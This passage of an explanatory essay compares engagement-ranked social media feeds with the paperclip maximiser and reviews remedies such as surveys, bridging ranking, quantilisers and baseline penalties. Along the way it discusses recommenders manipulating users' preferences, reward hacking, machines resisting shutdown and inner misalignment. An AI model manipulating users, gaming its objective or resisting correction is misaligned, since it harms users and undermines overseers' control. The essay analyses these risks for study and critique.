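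So companies do use rewards that extend beyond the next click, but these papers are too few to show how common the practice is. The gains also do not show whether the software found videos that people liked more, introduced them to creators they went on to follow, or made them more compulsive viewers.

Experiments such as Gauthier and colleagues' on X give better evidence that real feeds can change people. But X's ranking may have chosen posts for the immediate reactions they would get, and changed opinions only as a side effect. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says that X's algorithm wrongly treats outrage as interest, which would explain why users see unwelcome posts even if their tastes haven't changed. The experiments on YouTube found little sign of rabbit holes. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray,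 Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) calls the evidence for such effects mixed and notes that researchers define them in different ways.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment that comes closer to the feedback Russell describes. A platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good changed how people behaved. The recommender learned from the new behaviour, and both the feeds and people's engagement remained different after the campaign ended. However, people at the platform started this change, whereas Russell's claim requires the software to start it.

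Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering would make a good test. A system exploits user tampering if it would have learned to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' tastes. One forum contributor suggested a practical version in which the software chooses between an item that people are likely to click on and one that gets fewer clicks but polarises those who do click. A myopic system would choose the first. None of the field studies above ran such a test.

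Russell's mechanism is plausible for systems with long-term rewards, but there is no good evidence that it has produced political extremism. His historical claim is especially doubtful because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, recommender systems have traditionally optimised for immediate rewards. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much these systems manipulate users' preferences in practice.

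Even a reliable measurement would not settle which changes in people's preferences are harmful. Russell accepts that reading a newspaper changes what people want, and that this is often good for them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests worrying about changes that are large or rapid and that come mainly from the system, especially if they leave the person worse off. But people whose views have changed usually judge the result by their new views. Russell's example is a user who has become a neo-fascist and believes he was deluded before. The paperclip maximiser does not raise this problem, because it harms people without changing their values.

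### Comparing the two machines

| | Paperclip maximiser | Engagement-ranked feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | The number of paperclips | One score, built from many predicted reactions |
| Values left out | Everything else | Truth, well-being and effects on non-users, unless they affect engagement or staff add a rule |
| Planning | As far ahead as is useful | Often the next reaction, sometimes a session or longer |
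| Acquiring resources | Takes all the matter and energy it can reach | Competes for attention, but the company buys the computers |
| Resisting correction | Prevents changes to its goal | The software does not resist, but the company may |
| Scale of harm | Human extinction | Small average effects on a very large number of people, and worse for some |
| Switching it off | Impossible once it is powerful enough | Technically easy, but expensive for the company |

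A feed and a paperclip maximiser are most alike in what their objectives leave out. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems, says in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that most, and really all, large platforms select content mainly by engagement. Even a ranking formula with many weights, like X's, can leave out whether a post is true. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, which has no lasting use for people, a feed needs them to keep coming back, so it has to preserve some of what they value.

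A feed differs most from the paperclip maximiser in lacking the instrumental goals that make the maximiser dangerous, such as gathering resources and staying switched on. A feed's software chooses the order of posts, but it cannot copy itself to another computer or lock out an engineer. Russell argues that a machine certain of its objective behaves like a psychopath, while one that is unsure what people want would let them switch it off. A feed's objective is also fixed, yet the feed is easy to switch off, so certainty about the goal is evidently not enough to make a machine resist. The machine must also be able to foresee the shutdown and act to prevent it.

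User tampering is the closest a feed comes to having an instrumental goal. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it an instrumental goal because changing someone's opinions is a step towards more clicks. It is much narrower than taking control of everything within reach, but it could affect a great many people. Russell points out that platforms have billions of users and can nudge each of them hundreds of times a day.

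The obstacles to switching off a feed are mostly social. Meta turned off its ranking for thousands of users in the 2020 experiments, but a company that did this for everyone would probably lose money, because people would spend less time on its platforms. An individual who leaves may lose touch with friends. Some effects could outlast the ranking, as the experiment on X suggested. But people can study a feed's harms, complain about them and change the software, which they could not do after the paperclip machine had finished.

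### Who has the narrow goal?

A social media company resembles the paperclip maximiser more than its ranking software does. It makes long-term plans, acquires computers and can fight regulation. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that when technology executives imagine an AI that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences, they are describing how their own companies behave. If he is right, a feed that harms people to raise revenue is working as intended, and the fault lies with the company or the market that rewards it.

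LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, reaches a related conclusion using economists' account of delegation, in which a principal, such as an employer, hands a task to an agent, such as an employee. Delegation can fail because the agent has the wrong objective or because the principal cannot see what the agent is doing. LaCroix adds that an AI system may have several principals who want different things, so it can be well aligned with one and badly aligned with another. He expects the most serious conflicts when the people a system affects are not the ones who build, use or profit from it, as when an algorithm raises a company's profits while harming the public.

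Some feeds fit this description well. Before the test on the short-video feed, Kuaishou's researchers had tried the same system on the Kwai live-streaming feed with the explicit aim of raising revenue, and revenue rose by 38.64%. Revenue was the company's goal, so there was no gap between proxy and goal. Meta likewise treated teenagers' time as a goal in itself.

It is less clear that market competition forces companies to behave this way. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulated a society in which people either cooperate with their contacts or cheat them. A recommender suggests new contacts, and its engagement is the number of times people change contacts. Since people want to replace cheats, a recommender that always introduced them to more cheats got the most engagement, until everyone was cheating. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement usually left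 society worse off than those trained to increase cooperation. Competition between recommenders generally left people better off than either engagement maximisers or no recommendations.

This result suggests that too little competition might cause the harm. In real competition, though, a person who moves to a better platform cannot bring all their friends along, so a platform can keep its users in the kind of trap that Bursztyn and colleagues described.

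The other view is that companies have also got results they did not want. Facebook's 2018 change was partly meant to improve users' well-being, yet many users thought it had made their feeds worse. The campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* was meant to promote a social good but made the platform more engaging, though a platform might not object to that result. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the problem "runs deeper" than any platform's incentives, since even a well-meaning company can misread clicks. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, describes platforms as complex systems. Creators and users both react to the ranking, so the outcome may be one that nobody at the company chose.

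Both views can be right about the same feed at different times. Facebook does not seem to have expected its new measure to reward angry posts as much as it did, which looks like a badly chosen proxy. After its researchers explained this effect, the company chose to keep the measure. It made exceptions for a few subjects but otherwise protected its engagement, which is hard to explain as a mistake.

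Even so, a company differs from a paperclip maximiser because it has to obey laws and its staff have aims of their own. The paperclip maximiser would have no colleagues who might object to its plans. At Facebook, researchers warned their managers about the harm, and Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents to the public.

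## What can replace or restrain a harmful proxy?

The right remedy depends on what has gone wrong. A platform that misunderstands its users needs better information about them, but that would not have changed much at Facebook, which already knew about the harm. If the objective leaves out something people value, the remedy is to add it. Other measures work well in ordinary use but cause harm when a system optimises them too hard.

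### Asking people about posts

The most direct way to find out whether people value a post is to ask them. A platform can survey a few users, predict everyone else's answers and add the predictions to the ranking formula, as YouTube does with its star ratings. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop where five of the seven platforms present were already using such surveys. One platform said that its predictions typically correlated at only about 0.2 with people's actual answers.

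Platforms may gain from showing better posts, but the gain can take months to appear. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing some of its quality rules for a random group of users. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Companies usually test a change for only a week or two before deciding whether to launch it, and by then the lower-quality feed would probably have looked better in both experiments.

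More recent tests found benefits sooner. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks viewers how well a video matches their interests. Viewers confirmed fewer than half of the matches that Facebook's earlier rules had picked. In a test on more than 10 million people, ranking videos with a model based on the survey raised engagement by 5.2% and cut low survey ratings by 6.8%.

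In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, who also work at Meta, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model raised its accuracy at predicting next-day returns from 78% to 83%. Asking whether a video was worth the viewer's time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference. The researchers then used the "likely to return" predictions in a live feed for 14 days. Visits per user rose by 0.03%, and people clicked "not interested" 2.6% less. The researchers accept that such a short test cannot show whether users benefit in the long run.

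Asking users whether they expect to return also has a flaw, because people can correctly predict that they will keep doing something they would rather stop. A party guest who can't stop eating crisps could predict eating more, and many of the students who would have paid to abolish TikTok would presumably have said they were likely to open it the next day. The question therefore gives a better proxy for retention, which is what the company wants. Answers to "Was this worth your time?" may be closer to what the user wants, even though they did not help predict who would return.

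### Using one signal to interpret the others

Another approach still uses behavioural data, but without guessing what each action is worth. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) start from an "anchor", one action whose meaning they trust. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button, and assumed that people do not value the tweets they click it on.

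In a simplified version, suppose people never click the button on tweets they value, and click it on 1% of the tweets they don't. If they click it on 0.2% of the tweets they retweet, they don't value 20% of those tweets. If they click it on 0.5% of the tweets they reply to, they don't value half of those tweets. A retweet is therefore better evidence of value than a reply. The full method also allows for links between actions, such as having to open a tweet before replying to it, and can learn what combinations of actions mean.

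The method ranked retweets above replies and replies above clicks as evidence of value when applied to data from millions of Twitter users. This order seems sensible, and nobody had to choose it by hand. But the researchers deliberately avoided judging the method by engagement, and they did not test whether users preferred the resulting feed.

The method depends on strong assumptions. To estimate how people behave towards tweets they value, the researchers compared tweets recommended at random with tweets chosen by Twitter's software, and assumed that the second group contained more tweets that people valued. They warn that if the software had been built to attract clicks, clicks could look like a sign of value when they only reflected that objective.

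### Adding what the objective leaves out

Platforms have often added values to their feeds one at a time. In the cases Stray and colleagues collected, designers commonly noticed a problem, labelled examples of it, trained a model to recognise more, and then raised or lowered the ranking of whatever the model found. Platforms dealt with clickbait this way, but they have also used the method for positive aims. Spotify, for example, defined a fair playlist as one with artists at different levels of popularity.

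The process can take months or years for each problem, and it favours problems that designers and their friends notice. A volunteer food delivery service tried a more democratic method, in which drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how to match deliveries. According to the service's designers, the new system shared food out better and people thought it was fairer. Extending this method to billions of users who disagree about politics would be much harder.

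Language models make it easier to add a value to a feed's ranking, because they can label posts from a written description instead of thousands of examples. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that labels the basic human values expressed in each post on a person's X feed, then reorders the feed by how much weight the person gives each value. *Alexandria* (2025) offers a larger library of values and reorders the feed in real time through a browser extension. In one test, language models correctly identified which of two feeds had been ranked by a given set of values 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the ranking has a visible effect, but not that people are glad to have read the resulting feed.

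### Rewarding approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours material approved of by people who usually disagree with each other. Its largest test is Community Notes, in which volunteers on X write notes that correct posts or add context, and rate one another's notes. At first a note appeared if enough raters found it helpful. Contributors tended to favour notes from their own side, so a large faction could decide which notes everyone saw.

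In February 2022 the platform switched to a formula that tries to explain each rating, which *Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The two *f* terms place the rater and the note on a scale, which the software calculates from who has agreed with whom in the past. When both are on the same side, their product is positive, so the formula predicts a higher rating, and a good rating raises i_n less. The note appears if i_n is at least 0.40.

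Suppose 90 raters are at +1 on the scale and 10 are at −1. They are equally generous, the average rating is 0.3, and "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. If we leave out the real software's other corrections, two notes might fare like this:

| | Partisan note | Note with broad appeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found helpful by the 90 | 100% | 80% |
| Found helpful by the 10 | 0% | 80% |
| Found helpful overall | 90% | 80% |
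| Shown if 84% must find it helpful | Yes | No |
| Helpfulness score (i_n) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shown by the bridging formula | No | Yes |

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the seven or eight months before and after the switch. The division of contributors into two camps became less clear, even among those who took part in both periods. Contributors also became harsher, with negative interactions rising from 32% to 39% of the total. Independent judges rated the later notes higher on average, but with only 160 notes, the difference could be due to chance. Other changes on the platform at the time could also have affected the results.

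Requiring broad agreement reduces coverage and delays notes. Only about 13% of posts that receive a note ever display one, and it appears 26 hours after the post on average. Half of a post's reposts come within about six hours. If half of the remaining reposts came in each six hours after that, about 95% would come before a typical note appeared. The most divisive posts also seem less likely to get a note that both sides accept.

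### Five alternative feeds

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested related ideas on whole feeds. Stray and colleagues used language models to identify suitable posts for five different rankings:

- One promoted posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same but also demoted insults and moral outrage.
- The third replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
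- The fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both sides to value.
- The last added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views.

All five rankings appeared to reduce hostility between the parties, but only two had statistically significant effects when the researchers analysed each one separately. Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, and promoting constructive posts while demoting outrage reduced it by 0.042. The differences between the five were too small to show which was best.

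Across the five rankings, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X, counting only time on desktop computers. These figures suggest that X could have made its feed a little less divisive without losing any of its users' time, so a platform's existing ranking is not necessarily the best one even for its own purposes.

The changes reduced hostility, but an index of users' experiences on the platforms fell slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the team's lack of user testing may be partly responsible, or that news about political opponents may just be depressing.

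### Settings and protests

Platforms could let people choose their own feeds, and members of the Ranking Challenge team are building tools for this on Bluesky. But few people change their settings, so whoever picks the default makes the decision for most people. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few per cent of users used their ranking controls. When Instagram's owner, Meta, tested hiding like counts, 0.72% of people hid them if they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden if that was the default.

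Some users try to change feeds by working together. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports an online survey of 100 people, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with or avoided posts to influence what others saw. On TikTok, for example, readers have organised to promote books by marginalised authors.

The researchers modelled a platform that learns people's tastes from those of similar users. With limited data, it learns what the majority likes and recommends the same things to a minority with quite different tastes. If enough majority users deliberately interact with a niche item, the platform starts to learn the minority's tastes and recommends the item to them. If those majority users do this too much, the platform will classify them as part of the minority and their own recommendations will get worse.

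Fedorova and colleagues found that such a protest can also benefit the platform. The protesters interact more than they otherwise would, so a company that wants engagement has little reason to fix the fault that caused the protest. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, the protest also improved recommendations for niche readers with little loss of accuracy overall, but the simulation assumed that 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books would join in.

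### Won't the new measure become a target too?

Any measure that affects a ranking gives people a reason to manipulate it. Users already report posts they disagree with to get them hidden, and some platforms limit how much such reports count. Community Notes has a subtler version of this problem, because new contributors earn the right to write notes by rating in line with the eventual consensus. Bertani and colleagues suggest that this may encourage "not helpful" ratings, since pointing to an obvious flaw takes less work than checking whether a note's sources support it.

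Companies can also manipulate measures. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the survey question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. The survey then looks like independent evidence of what users want, even though the platform chose the question because the answers supported the change.

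Some measures are much harder to manipulate than others, though there is good reason not to treat any of them as a permanent solution. A publisher can buy a thousand comments but cannot easily get a thousand supporters into a survey that the platform sends to randomly chosen users. A platform could also keep some survey questions out of the ranking formula and use them only to check the formula's effects. Creators would then have no direct reason to try to influence those answers, though the company's staff might if their bonuses depended on them.

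### Choosing at random from the best options

If every measure eventually fails when optimised hard enough, one response is to optimise it less. In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a system called a quantiliser that does this. It starts with a range of actions that people have reason to trust, such as those a competent person might take. It then ranks them by the objective and picks one at random from the top portion.

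Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and the objective scores them from 1 to 1,000. A flaw in the objective gives the highest score to a plan that would be a disaster.

| How the system chooses | Average score | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from all the plans | 500.5 | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 10% | 950.5 | 1% |
| At random from the top 1% | 995.5 | 10% |
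| Always the highest score | 1,000 | 100% |

Choosing from the top tenth gives up about 5% of the maximum score and avoids the disaster 99 times out of 100. In general, choosing from the top fraction *q* makes any outcome at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was to begin with. At the railway junction with a million settings, where the agent is wrong about just the worst one, choosing from the top 1% would cause the crash only about once in 10,000 attempts.

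The protection weakens with repetition. A system that takes a 1% risk of disaster 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. The protection also relies on the starting range being fairly safe. If 50 of the 1,000 plans were disastrous and all 50 scored in the top tenth, choosing at random from that tenth would lead to disaster half the time. For a task that no person could do, a trusted starting range of actions may be hard to find.

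### Staying close to a trusted baseline

A related approach subtracts a penalty from the system's score when its behaviour differs from a trusted baseline. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues worked out how much departure is safe when the proxy has a known correlation, *r*, with the true goal under the baseline:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

Both gains are in standard deviations. *D*, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new behaviour is from the baseline, and is 0 if the two are the same. For a system that picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the baseline's options, *D* is 1/*q* − 1.

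Suppose that *r* is 0.9 and the proxy scores follow a bell curve.

| Portion selected | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 0.18 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | None (the formula allows a loss) |

The proxy gain keeps rising as selection gets stricter, but the guarantee is strongest when the system selects around the top fifth. Stricter selection might still help, as it did when errors were independent and followed a bell curve, but the correlation alone no longer rules out harm. With a correlation of only 0.2, which one platform reported for its survey predictions, there is no guarantee in this example, however gently the system selects.

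Laidlaw and colleagues penalised a system for departing from a baseline, measuring the departure by how often the system ends up in each situation rather than by its individual actions. This matters because a slight change in steering can put a car in a ditch. Their tests included traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks like those on which Pan and colleagues had found reward hacking. Their penalty usually protected the true goal better than the standard one based on actions. But a penalty can reduce engagement, as Carroll and colleagues' penalty on changing users' tastes did, and it discourages improvements that the baseline never tried.

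Maier and colleagues argue for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They point out that even a perfect objective would not be enough, because the trained system will still differ somewhat from what the objective specifies. Training is never complete, the training data never cover every situation, and no model can represent every possible behaviour. This is a convincing reason not to rely on better measures alone, but it is less helpful for deciding where to set the limit, because the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful is unknown. Developers who set a cautious limit would give up some real benefits, but with a looser one they might stop too late.

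### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can end up better off with an incomplete objective by revising it at regular intervals. In their example of a feed with four attributes, the system raises revenue and interaction quality to 6 each, while diversity and well-being fall to 3.74 each. The designer then tells it to raise diversity and well-being instead. If the designer switches back when those two reach 6 and the other two have fallen to 3.74, the feed's total value stays between 19.5 and 20. Under the original objective, it would have fallen to 14.1.

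A designer who can revise the objective never has to write a complete one, but does have to notice what the system is neglecting. Facebook's exceptions for health and politics were such revisions, but they came late. Revision also requires the system to wait, because a review cannot repair irreversible damage done since the last one.

### Which remedies suit a feed, and which a capable agent?

| Remedy | Best suited to | Main cost |
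| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveys and quality measures | Feeds | Often a short-term loss of engagement, sometimes a gain |
| Added values and bridging | Feeds | Small changes in use, and a slightly worse experience for some users |
| Settings and chosen feeds | The few users who want them | Little, because few people use them |
| Quantilisers | Agents whose worst mistakes are rare but disastrous | A lower score, and failure on tasks that need unusual plans |
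| Baseline penalties | Both, if a good baseline exists | Lost improvements |
| Regular revision | Feeds, and agents that accept correction | Constant measurement and delay |

Better measures and regular revision are a sensible starting point for a feed, because its harms mostly build up slowly and its operators can change it within days. A quantiliser would add little, because a feed shows dozens of posts and one bad choice is rarely a catastrophe. Companies will probably adopt changes that help retention without being prompted to. They have much less reason to adopt changes that reduce engagement or mainly help people who don't use the platform, so settlements and regulation matter most for those.

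A very capable agent needs limits on optimisation more than a slightly better objective, since it might find the one case its designers got wrong. But the limits have to work on the agent that training produces, and inner misalignment may leave that agent with some other aim even if developers include a penalty in the training objective. Restrictions outside the agent, such as denying it access to money or to other computers, apply whatever aim it has learned, but people must be able to enforce them against a system that may be better at planning than they are.
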